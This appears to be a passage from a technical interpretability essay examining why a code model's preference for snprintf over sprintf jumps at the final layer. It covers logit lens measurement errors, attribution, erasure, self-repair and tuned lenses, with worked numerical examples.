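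Qian and Scherrer (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They copied states between runs and observed what the models wrote. In Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, states from around 41% to 56% of the way through the network switched the output to English, almost regardless of which sentence they came from. The sentence's content began to transfer one layer later. The specific target language settled only at 71% to 88% of the way through. This last estimate is the weakest because it comes from pairs of closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, where copying changed at most 12% of Gemma's outputs. Qian and Scherrer also warn that a copy with no effect does not show that the information is absent. It may be at other positions, or the models may need it at several layers at once.

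The translation work makes it more credible that snprintf's late jump is a general conversion into vocabulary. It shows that a token's probability can stay near zero for most of the network while the model already holds much of the information that determines the token. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese words emerged over five to ten layers, while snprintf's reported jump happens at a single layer. If that jump is a general conversion, many tokens unrelated to security should jump at the same layer.

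### Predictions for each check

A measurement error, such as an off-by-one layer number, would undermine all four possibilities, so checking for errors comes first, although this check can't distinguish between them. Each prediction below assumes that a block does only one thing. A block that does several at once should give intermediate results.

| Check | Re-encoding (model D) | Combination (model C and its variant) | Transport | Rescaling or suppression |
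|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the last block adds to each of the two logits | The change in the margin follows the stored choice | The change depends on which facts occur together | The change begins with the attention part | Rescaling multiplies all logits by one factor; suppression lowers the logit of sprintf |
| Late jumps for other tokens | Common, even for tokens unrelated to security | Mostly limited to choices that need a similar combination | Common where the deciding fact lies elsewhere in the text | Rescaling affects every token; suppression mainly affects the rival |
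| Affine translation of the state before the last block | Recovers the final margin on new prompts | Partly works for model C and fails for the variant | Fails at this position but may work at the other one | Works after rescaling; after suppression, works if the signal against sprintf is readable |
| Simple classifier for the choice, before the last block | Succeeds | Succeeds for model C; gets at most three of the variant's four cases right | Fails at this position but may succeed at the other one | Succeeds if earlier layers already hold the preference or the signal against sprintf |
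| Copying this position's state from a run that chose snprintf, just before the last block | Output changes to snprintf | Output changes to snprintf | Output stays sprintf until the other position's state changes too | Output changes to snprintf |
| Changing the facts one at a time, just before the last block | Effects add up | Effects do not add up | A fact matters only at the position that holds it | Rescaling changes the size of every effect; suppression alone predicts neither result |

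## Ruling out errors of measurement

Every explanation in the table above assumes that the curve is correct. But several ordinary mistakes can produce a last-layer jump that isn't in the model, or make a gradual rise look sudden. With an open model, checking for them takes a few lines of code and no training, so it makes sense to start there. A matching curve from a tuned lens, as reported for snprintf, doesn't replace these checks, because both lenses normally use the same layer numbers, tokens and prompts, and a mistake in any of these would affect both curves.

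### Which state is "layer 31"?

Many researchers run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers software library. According to *Model outputs*, a page in the version 5.10.2 documentation, the library can return one state for the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first block) and one for the output of each block. A model with 32 blocks therefore returns 33 states, as a Llama 2 model does in *Embeddings from llama2*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum.

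Python numbers the entries from zero, so entry 31 is the state that enters the last block and entry 32 is the state that leaves it. Some researchers number the blocks from zero instead. For example, nostalgebraist's original logit lens post, *interpreting GPT*, numbers the 48 blocks of GPT-2 from 0 to 47. The reported "layer 31" could therefore be the state before or after the last block.

A single table can mix the two ways of counting. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project that tracks how tokens rise in rank from layer to layer, lists GPT-2 with 13 layers and Qwen3-0.6B with 28. This version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks and 13 states, while Qwen3-0.6B has 28 blocks and 29 states, so Rathi seems to have counted states for one model and blocks for the other. The difference hardly matters for comparing broad patterns across depth, as Rathi does, but it would matter a great deal for a claim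 about a single layer.

If the curve has another point after the jump, the layers may be misnumbered. A researcher can check the numbering by attaching a hook, a small function that records a block's output as the model runs, to the second-to-last block. The recorded output should be identical to entry 31. The researcher can also check that the plot shows every layer. nostalgebraist left out every other intermediate layer to keep the plots small, and on such a plot a rise spread over two blocks looks like a single step.

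### Normalising each state exactly once

The logit lens has to normalise each state, but the library may already have normalised the last one in the list and not the others. Hugging Face warns that the last entry doesn't always match a separate output called `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it. The page with this warning doesn't list those models. In *Last layer hidden state*, a forum user working with an old version of the library (3.1.0) asked whether GPT-2's last returned state comes from before or after the final normalisation. The company Modular avoids the ambiguity in its software by offering states with and without the final normalisation as separate options.

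For a model with the same structure as Llama, a short test gives the answer:

```python
out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
last = out.hidden_states[-1]

with_norm = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(last))
without_norm = model.lm_head(last)
```

Here `lm_head` is the unembedding matrix. One of the two results should equal the model's logits, `out.logits`, apart from small rounding differences. If `without_norm` matches, the last state was already normalised. If neither matches, something else is wrong, or the model has an extra step after the unembedding matrix. Gemma 2, for example, compresses its logits into the range from −30 to 30.

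Code that normalises every entry in the list will normalise such a last state twice. In RMSNorm, the normalisation that Llama models use, each coordinate is divided by the overall size of the vector and multiplied by a learned number, its gain:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{rms}(h)},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the square root of the average squared coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If all the gains are equal and positive, a second pass changes nothing. If they are unequal, it applies them again and distorts the vector. Take a state with two coordinates, (1, 1), and gains of 0.5 and 2. One pass gives (0.5, 2), and a second gives about (0.17, 2.74). If the margin is five times the first coordinate minus the second, it is +0.5 after one pass and −1.9 after two. The second pass has reversed the preference between the two functions, and only at the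 last point of the curve.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous because the test above doesn't catch it. It happens when the code never normalises anything but the library has already normalised the last state, so only the last point of the curve is correct. If the raw states are about a tenth of the size they would have after normalisation, their logits are also about a tenth of what they should be. A token whose logit should be 15 units above each of 50,000 others then leads by only 1.5, and its probability falls from 0.985 to 0.00009. The curve stays near zero and jumps at the last layer, just as in the reported case, although correct normalisation might show that the token was already likely many layers earlier. (Raw states that are too large make the middle layers look too confident.) One symptom is that the probabilities of likely tokens of every kind jump at the last layer, while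 earlier predictions are spread almost evenly over the vocabulary.

Catching this mistake requires running the last layer through the same code as the others. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide, includes a program that does this. It uses a hook on every block to record the block's output directly, then applies the final normalisation once to each recorded state. If the last reading matches the model's logits, the same function is also suitable for the earlier states.

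In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist describes the states as block outputs after normalisation but before its learned coordinate-by-coordinate step, which applies the gains. Leaving out the gains is correct if the code has already merged them into the unembedding matrix, as some software does. Otherwise, it distorts the reading.

For lenses that add their own matrix, another check is to replace that matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and set any added offset to zero. The result should match the plain logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post about a lens that uses such a matrix to correct for changes between layers, describes setting it to the identity as the first of two checks on the code.

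All of these tests should compare logits, because a match between the most probable tokens is too weak. The forum post *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question* describes a hand-built lens for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The poster expected the last state to reproduce the model's answer, but the first token was always the same Chinese character, whatever the question. The tokens after it were correct, so comparing only the most probable tokens at those positions would have missed the problem.

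A likely cause is in the posted code, which always reads the first position the library returns. For later tokens, the library returns only the newest position, but for the first new token it returns every position in the prompt, so the code decodes the beginning of the prompt instead of the end. The state there can't depend on the question that follows, which would explain why the output never changed.

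The code makes a second mistake by subtracting the mean from each state before rescaling it, whereas RMSNorm rescales without subtracting the mean. This mistake is easy to miss because the tokens are still correct. An error like this often leaves the top token unchanged but may change its probability and its margin over a rival.

### Is snprintf one token?

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may keep snprintf whole or break it into pieces. Larger vocabularies have room for more long names. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the original Mistral 7B has one of 32,000, so a name that is whole in one model may be split in the other. Comparisons across model families depend on how each model splits the two function names, and Sandoval doesn't say how the models in the reported case split either one.

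The right place to read the margin depends on the split. These are possible splits, not the output of a particular tokeniser:

| snprintf | sprintf | Where to read the margin |
|---|---|---|
| `snprintf` | `sprintf` | Just before the name |
| `sn` + `printf` | `sprintf` | Just before the name, comparing `sn` with `sprintf` |
| `sn` + `printf` | `s` + `printf` | Just before the name, comparing `sn` with `s` |
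| `s` + `nprintf` | `s` + `printf` | One token later, after `s` |

In the last row, following only the first piece, as some studies do, can badly mislead a researcher, because the curve for `s` rises whichever function the model is about to write. A 250-fold jump in `s` could come entirely from sprintf. In the third row the first pieces differ, but `s` could begin many other names and `sn` could begin snapshot, so the probability of `sn` is only an upper limit on the probability of snprintf.

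For the model's final output, the probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the ones before:

$$P(\text{name}\mid x) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

To calculate the probability of a name that is split into several tokens, a researcher appends the tokens to the prompt one at a time and multiplies their probabilities. Lens readings from an intermediate layer can be multiplied in the same way, but the result is harder to interpret because the model never produces text from that layer. Multiplying also makes the rise in probability across layers steeper. If the probabilities of two tokens each rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of the name rises from 0.01 to 0.81, an 81-fold increase instead of a ninefold one.

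Rathi scores a word at each layer by its worst-ranked token, on the principle that a word is settled only when its hardest token is. This is reasonable for measuring when a whole word is ready, but it can mislead when the choice is between two functions, because a late-settling token that both names share would make the choice itself look late. It is simpler to find the first token at which the names differ, append everything before it to the prompt, and measure the margin there.

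Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows, so snprintf with and without a leading space are different tokens. If the researcher tracks the wrong one, its curve stays low through the last layer even when the model writes snprintf. A stray space at the end of the prompt is also a problem, because the model can no longer use the token that includes the space and has to continue with one that is rare in that position. To avoid both problems, the researcher should let the model complete the line and track the exact token IDs it produces.

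### Probabilities and log-odds

An earlier section showed that the softmax can make a steady rise look sudden. To check whether this explains the snprintf jump, we can convert probabilities to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A token's log-odds equal its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the other tokens' logits, so they don't flatten out as probabilities do near zero.

If the probability of snprintf rises from 0.001 to 0.25, it increases 250-fold, but its log-odds rise by 5.8 units, from −6.9 to −1.1. The table compares a steady gain of one unit per block with a jump of 5.8 units in the last block.

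| Blocks still to run | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain, log-odds | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.1 | −3.1 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Steady gain, probability | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Single jump, log-odds | −6.9 | −6.9 | −6.9 | −6.9 | −6.9 | −1.1 |
| Single jump, probability | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

With a steady gain in log-odds, the last block multiplies the probability by only 2.3, adding a little over half of the final value. A 250-fold rise between neighbouring layers requires a gain of at least 5.5 units of log-odds, whatever the starting probability, so the choice of scale can't turn a gradual rise into a jump of that size.

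This helps with the reported case only if the 250-fold rise is measured from just before the last block to just after it. The second-hand account doesn't give the starting layer. If the rise is relative to layer 20, or to an average over the earlier layers, the same 5.5 units could have built up over many blocks.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) similarly argues that when an ability seems to appear suddenly as language models get larger, the cause is often the way researchers score it. If an answer counts only when all five of its tokens are right, and each is right independently half the time, the model scores 3%. When each token is right 90% of the time, the score is 59%. A measure that gives credit for each token shows steady improvement instead. The same reasoning applies to a probability curve over layers, and to a name's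 probability when it is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces. But if a jump between neighbouring layers remains in log-odds, the probability scale doesn't explain it.

A reader can also calculate the margin between snprintf and sprintf from their published probabilities, as $\ln(p_{\text{safe}}/p_{\text{unsafe}})$, without access to the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones, uses the same calculation on models whose providers reveal only some log-probabilities.

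Ranks are also useful, but they have their own distortions. A tiny change in logit can move a token up thousands of places when thousands of tokens have nearly equal logits, while a large gain near the top may not change its rank at all. Still, ranks show that late rises aren't only a product of the probability scale. Rathi tracked the rank of the correct next word in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2, and found a group of words whose rank improved sharply only in the last quarter of the layers. The model's prediction was wrong for 86.1% of these words, even when near-synonyms counted as correct. Tokens that rise late therefore often fail to rank first, as may be true in the reported case. However, the analysis covered ordinary English prose and excluded code.

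A rule for recording when a token "settles" can also make tokens falsely appear to settle at the last layer. Rathi requires a token's rank to stay exactly the same for five consecutive layers, and assigns any token that never meets this requirement to the final layer. In a 28-layer model, a token that reaches its final rank at layer 25 has too few layers left to qualify, so the rule records it as settling at layer 28, along with tokens that never settle. A count of last-layer arrivals based on this rule would be much too high.

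### Averages over prompts

A curve averaged over many prompts can look quite different from the curve for any one of them. Suppose 100 prompts all give snprintf a probability of 0.001 before the last block. In one model, the last block raises the probability to 0.25 for every prompt. In another, it raises the probability to almost 1 for 25 prompts and leaves it at 0.001 for the other 75. The average rises from 0.001 to about 0.25 in both models, so a paper that shows only the average would not reveal that the probability stayed the same for most prompts in the second.

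Averaging log-odds doesn't solve the problem. If the 25 prompts in the second model reach 0.998, the average log-odds is about −3.6, which is far from the value for any prompt. The median, −6.9, is correct for the typical prompt but doesn't reflect the 25 that jumped. The average before the jump can also mislead, because an average probability of 0.001 could come from one prompt at 0.1 and 99 close to zero. Averaging can also hide jumps, because if each prompt jumps sharply at a different layer, the average rises smoothly.

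The remedy is to plot each prompt's margin as a thin line, with the median drawn over them. A table of how much the last block adds to each prompt's margin would work nearly as well. If the lines fall into separate groups, each group needs its own summary.

Chlenski and colleagues illustrate the effect of such groups with a comparison of the log-odds that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o assigned to the answers "true" and "false" on a set of reading questions. Across all the questions, one model's log-odds explained 66% of the variation in the other's. When the questions were split by correct answer, the share fell to 42% in one group and 35% in the other. Much of the overall agreement came from both models separating the true cases from the false ones.

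In the snprintf case, it is worth grouping the prompts by which function the model went on to write, but these groups are guaranteed to differ at the last layer because the outcome depends on the values there. Suppose every prompt has a margin of zero before the last block, which then raises the margin by 3 for half the prompts and lowers it by 3 for the rest. If a paper shows only the prompts where the model wrote snprintf, the last layer will seem to favour snprintf every time, although its average effect is zero. To avoid this, researchers can also group the prompts by something set before the run, such as the size of the buffer or whether the request mentioned security.

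## Measuring what the last layer adds, for this token and for others

If the jump remains once the layer numbers, normalisation, tokens and prompts are correct, the next step is to find what produced it. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can split the final margin between snprintf and sprintf into the amount each part of the network added. This method, called direct logit attribution, requires one run of the model per prompt and no training.

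### Splitting the margin into contributions

The final state just before the function name is the embedding $e$ of the token at that position, plus the output $a_\ell$ of every attention part and the output $f_\ell$ of every MLP. RMSNorm divides this sum by its size, $s_L = \mathrm{rms}(h_L)$, and applies the gains $g$. The gains never change, so we can fold them into the direction that separates the two tokens:

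$$v = g \odot (w_{\text{safe}} - w_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The margin is then

$$m = \frac{v\cdot e}{s_L} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{v\cdot a_\ell}{s_L} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{v\cdot f_\ell}{s_L}.$$

Each term is the direct contribution of one part of the model. A model with 32 blocks has 65 terms. Their sum should equal the model's actual margin, so comparing the two is a useful test of the code. With LayerNorm, the researcher also subtracts the mean of each output's coordinates from that output and adds one constant for the learned offset.

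The terms share a divisor that depends on all of them, so they are additive only if the divisor is held fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) fixes it at its value in the original run. The study used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family.

The last block's two terms usually don't add up to the jump in the logit lens curve. The lens reading before the last block uses the size of the state at that point, $s_{L-1}$, whereas the attribution uses the final size. With $m_{L-1}$ for the lens margin just before the last block, the jump is

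$$m - m_{L-1} = \frac{v\cdot a_L}{s_L} + \frac{v\cdot f_L}{s_L} + \left(\frac{s_{L-1}}{s_L} - 1\right) m_{L-1}.$$

The third term is the effect of rescaling. In this made-up example, the last block doubles the size of the state:

| | Logit of snprintf | Logit of sprintf | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens reading before the last block | −1 | 5 | −6 |
| Rescaling | +0.5 | −2.5 | +3 |
| Attention | +1 | 0 | +1 |
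| MLP | +5.5 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Final value | 6 | 3 | +3 |

The margin rises by 9, but the block's output accounts for only 6. The other 3 arise because the larger state halves sprintf's existing lead.

Attribution credits the part that writes to the residual stream, even if another part supplied the information. In most models, the MLP runs after the attention part of the same block and receives its output. If attention brings in the buffer size and the MLP turns it into a preference for snprintf, the MLP gets nearly all the credit. A small attention term therefore doesn't rule out transport of information by attention. A large one is more informative. Attention output is a sum over earlier positions, so a researcher can split the term by position and check whether most of it came from the line that declares the buffer.

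### Is snprintf rising or sprintf falling?

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single token's logit means little without a reference point. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. The separate columns for snprintf and sprintf need this correction, but the margin doesn't, because any amount shared by both logits cancels.

If the logits in the table are relative to that average, the logit for snprintf rises by 7 and the logit for sprintf falls by 2. The fall comes entirely from rescaling, because the block's output raises the sprintf logit slightly.

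A fall in sprintf's logit may have nothing to do with security. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in their model tended to lower the logit of whichever token was about to rank first. The more an attention layer raised that token, the more these MLPs lowered it, and disabling the attention layer weakened this effect. If a code model does the same, its last block will narrow the gap between sprintf and snprintf on any prompt where sprintf leads before that block. To check for this, a researcher can look at prompts where snprintf already leads. If the block lowers snprintf there, it is lowering the leading token rather than favouring the safe function.

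### The same contribution in models D and C

By the last block, model D has already made the choice, while model C still has to combine two facts. Neither model has a final normalisation, so the last block's contribution is exactly what it adds to the margin. On prompts that lead to snprintf, it adds 9 in both models, taking the margin from −6 to +3. A researcher therefore couldn't tell the two models apart by finding that the last block supplied all of snprintf's rise.

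Breaking the contribution down by prompt doesn't help either:

| Buffer small? | Input can be long? | Added in model D | Added in model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +9 | +9 |
| Yes | No | +3 | +3 |
| No | Yes | +3 | +3 |
| No | No | +3 | +3 |

The table doesn't prove that the last block combined the two facts. The extra 6 appears only when both facts hold, but the same is true in model D, where an earlier layer combined them and the last block passes on the result. Attribution measures the block's output, so it can't show whether the facts arrived separately or already combined.

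Comparing prompts separates the part of the jump that could affect the choice from the part that couldn't. Both models add at least 3 on every prompt, whichever function they choose, so only the difference between prompts, 9 − 3 = 6, can distinguish one choice from the other.

### Erasure

Attribution can mislead when one part of a network removes what another part wrote. The clearest demonstration is now three years old and comes from a very small model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a transformer with four layers, trained on web text and Python code. They measured how much of an earlier output $b$ a later vector $a$ contains with the projection ratio

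$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if $a$ contains all of $b$ and −1 if adding $a$ would cancel $b$ completely.

The output of one attention head in the first layer stayed in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues stopped those six heads from receiving the first head's output, 91% of that output remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in a normal run. The later heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written, not just adding a constant that pointed the other way.

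Attribution gave a misleading result for the first head. One prompt ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". Attribution indicated that the first head helped the model favor "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so it can't have come from anything in the sentence. The same replacement eliminated the large contributions of four other heads.

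No later block can erase the last block's output, but the last block may itself be erasing earlier output that lowered snprintf's margin. Suppose an early layer's output incidentally lowers the margin by 6, and the last block erases it. The curve stays flat and then jumps, and attribution assigns +6 to the last block, although the block has only removed the earlier layer's effect. Model D may contain an example, since its last block adds $6 + c$ and the 6 cancels the −6 already there. To look for erasure in a real model, a researcher can calculate the projection ratio between the last block's output and each earlier part's output. Strongly negative values would suggest that some of the jump comes from erasure.

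Newer evidence on erasure is limited. Lombardo and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's update with the direction of the state it was added to. In all eight of their models, the two were almost at right angles throughout, but least so in the final phase. Because the study used the absolute value of the cosine, the final-phase result could mean either that late updates cancel earlier content or that they reinforce it.

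Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, because spurious contributions tend to cancel in the average, and combining attribution with patching.

### Self-repair

One can check an attribution by disabling part of the model and measuring how far the token's logit falls. McGrath and colleagues did this for every layer, on factual prompts such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced a layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers also lose the original output.

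This happened because later layers compensated. For example, after the researchers disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than it did in the intact model. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect by subtraction. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

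Little such compensation can happen in the last block. If a researcher disables the last MLP, only the final normalisation can still respond, but if they disable the last attention part, the MLP after it can respond too. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures agreed better in late layers.

The problem is greater when researchers disable earlier layers to test whether they determine the choice. If the last block compensates, snprintf may remain likely and the earlier layer will seem unimportant. The last block's contribution will also be larger than in normal runs. Both results would make the model appear to choose later than it does. Researchers should measure the last block's contribution in normal runs and separately report any change after an intervention.

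### What the last layers do to tokens in general

A late rise is ordinary and doesn't require anything specific to security. In Qwen3-0.6B, Rathi's late-rising group contained 6,017 of 36,323 tokens, or about one in six. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a more uniform pattern in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks. For every concept family it plotted, logit lens accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

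Lombardo and colleagues offer an explanation for the general pattern. They found the directions along which each layer's trained correction acted most strongly and measured how much these directions overlapped from one layer to the next. The overlap rose over the first 20% of the depth, stayed roughly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. At 30% to 50% of positions, the plain logit lens did not rank the eventual token first until that final phase. Deeper models had a longer middle phase but almost the same number of layers in the final phase.

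In the final phase, the MLP updates were also larger than the attention updates in both the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. So if most of snprintf's jump is attributed to the last MLP, that is roughly what we would expect for any token, although an update's size doesn't determine how much it changes a particular logit. A jump that came mainly from attention would be more unusual.

Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their study is correlational. Only about 4% of the text they used to train the corrections came from GitHub. Haim and McNamee instead intervened on the state at the last position in a variant of their calendar experiment. They replaced its direction with the average direction of states that led to a different month, but kept its length. This worked in the same late layers as their full steering vectors. Changing only the length had no effect at any layer.

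Haim and McNamee suggest that length only makes the output distribution sharper or flatter. Their formula omits the final normalisation, so the explanation can't be right as written. However, the experimental result doesn't depend on that explanation.

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026), a study of eight code models, provides the only measurement here on C code. It tracked the alignment of a "vulnerability direction" across layers, using 1,618 examples of paired C code. Alignment stayed at 87% to 88% from layer 3 to layer 23 and dropped to 70% at layer 27. Memory-safety bugs, which include buffer overflows, followed much the same pattern as injection and other types. The encoding of vulnerability thus seems to change near the output. Representation drift could explain the drop, but so could the model starting to use the information there.

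These results make a late rise unsurprising, but they don't fully explain the reported curve. The rise in Gemma-2-2B took several layers, and the final phase that Lombardo and colleagues describe would cover about seven blocks of a 32-block model. If snprintf gains 5.5 units of log-odds in one block, its rise is more abrupt than these averages. But averaging over many tokens smooths out individual jumps, so we would need single-token curves to know how unusual this jump is.

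### Neurons that adjust confidence and frequency

Some neurons (single units inside an MLP) in the last block affect every token at once. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two kinds, in models that are now several generations old.

Entropy neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Their output makes the state larger, and the final normalisation then shrinks all the logits together. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by fixing a neuron at its average value, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding it constant. Holding the normalisation constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

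They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. These neurons strongly affected the model's confidence but rarely changed which token ranked first. On repeated text, limiting the activity of one such neuron in GPT-2 Small reduced output entropy by up to 70%.

Standard attribution assigns these neurons almost no effect because it treats the normalisation as fixed. Their effect appears in the rescaling term of the equation for the jump. If snprintf is already the leading token, a last block that uses these neurons less than usual could raise its probability considerably without directly adding to its margin.

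Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training text. If such a neuron acts with strength $\kappa$, it changes the margin by

$$\kappa\,(\ln q_{\text{safe}} - \ln q_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where each $q$ is a token's frequency. Suppose sprintf is four times as common as snprintf. A neuron with $\kappa = -1$, which favours rare tokens, then moves the margin 1.4 units towards snprintf, on a prompt about buffers or on any other. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found a neuron that suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones in this way.

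Frequency also affects the unembedding matrix. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) plotted the length of each token's row against the token's frequency for OLMo-1B early in training. Row length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreased. At the same angle to the final state, a longer row gives a logit that is larger in magnitude. The logits of two names with different frequencies may therefore respond differently to the same update, even if the model treats the choice between them like any other.

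### Matched function names as a control

A researcher can test whether the jump is related to security by measuring it for pairs of function names where neither choice is safer. One such pair is printf, which writes to standard output, and fprintf, which writes to a stream the program specifies. Another is fmin and fmax, which return the smaller and the larger of two numbers.

The names in a good control pair are about as common as snprintf and sprintf, with a similar ratio between them. These frequencies should come from code, since snprintf is rare in ordinary prose. For models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, a researcher can count the names directly. For other models, a large public collection of C code is a reasonable substitute. The names should also split into tokens in a similar way, and the preceding code should determine which name is correct.

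The prompts for each pair should come in two groups that differ only in the facts that decide the answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* offers a useful template, with 25 two-answer families, about 22 items per answer and consistent wording within a family. With equal numbers of prompts in each group, the share of the choice that the last block supplies directly is

$$R = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_1 - \bar{\Delta}_2}{\bar{m}_1 - \bar{m}_2}.$$

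Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the last block's average direct contribution to the margin, $\bar{m}$ is the average final margin, and the subscripts mark which name the prompts call for, the first or the second. Anything the block adds equally on every prompt cancels out, including a constant preference for rarer names. In models D and C, $R$ is $(9-3)/(3-(-3)) = 1$, so the last block supplies all of the difference between the two groups. If the model hardly distinguishes the groups, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ is meaningless, so such pairs should be left out.

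The researcher then compares $R$ for snprintf and sprintf with $R$ for the control pairs. With 39 controls, a pair no different from the rest would rank first by chance one time in 40. The researcher should also compare the size of the jump in log-odds in the same way, because the reported curve shows that jump.

If the controls jump just as much, the jump is not evidence of anything specific to security, and the last block could still be either re-encoding all these choices or computing them. Including choices of different difficulty in the controls would help distinguish the two. For fmin and fmax, one set of prompts could ask for the smaller or the larger number. Another could ask for the best or the worst score, after a comment stating whether scores are penalties or rewards. The best penalty and the worst reward both require fmin, so neither fact alone determines the answer, as in the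 exactly-one variant of model C. If only the second set jumps, it becomes more likely that the last block combines the two facts. If both sets jump equally, a general conversion into vocabulary is the simpler explanation.

If snprintf jumps more than the controls, security is only one possible reason. The cause might instead be its extra argument, or something about functions that write to memory. Testing other pairs in which one function is safer, such as fgets and gets, would help narrow this down.

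Sandoval writes that the failure is "concentrated right where format gets resolved". If the last layer settles the format of code in general, harmless function names should jump there too, so equal jumps for those names and snprintf wouldn't refute this claim. But the snprintf curve would then not be evidence that a security signal competes with format at that layer, and only other experiments could support that idea. Neither the preprint's abstract nor Sandoval's posts mention a comparison with harmless names.

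## Reading earlier layers through a trained translation

To test whether a choice existed before the last block, we can train a fixed map that translates the state entering that block. If the block only re-encodes the choice, the map should reveal it one block early. This test is more direct than comparing function names, which can't show whether the choice already existed. The standard tool is the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues.

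### How the tuned lens works

For each layer, the tuned lens has a translator, which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ with $d \times d$ entries and a vector $b_\ell$ with $d$ entries. It applies the translator and then reads the result as the logit lens would:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector can correct a fixed offset between layers, and the matrix can correct a change in encoding. The model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix stay unchanged.

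To train a translator, the researcher runs ordinary text through the model and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's final distribution $p$. The loss is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over all positions in the text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\right].$$

A translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. But a translator can improve its match by predicting what the later layers will do, which is a serious weakness for the snprintf question.

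Each translator starts as the identity matrix and a zero vector, so before training it is equivalent to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. When possible, they used the validation set of the model's pretraining data. Training translators for every layer of a model took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

Larger models need much larger translators, because the matrix grows with the square of $d$. At $d = 4096$, each translator has 16.8 million entries, and a model with 32 blocks needs more than 500 million. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) reduce this number in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* by learning only a correction to the identity, built from two matrices of width 64. At the same $d$, that takes about 3% as many entries. On GPT-2 Small, the average KL divergence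 rose only from 0.543 to 0.600.

Anyone using a published lens for the snprintf question should check whether it keeps the model's last block in the readout. Belrose and colleagues kept it for GPT-Neo and left it out for Pythia. A lens that keeps the last block runs that block on the translated state, so it could show snprintf at an earlier layer even if the last block computes it.

### Tests on the models of 2023

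The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it predicted text better in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tried.

They also measured how well a translator trained on one layer works on another. The transfer penalty is the resulting increase in the lens's prediction error. In Pythia 12B, the penalty was low between neighbouring layers. Across all pairs of layers, its rank correlation with the similarity of their covariance matrices was −0.78, so layers whose states vary in similar ways can mostly share a translator. This links the drift in covariance to a change in encoding that an affine map can correct, at least for text in general.

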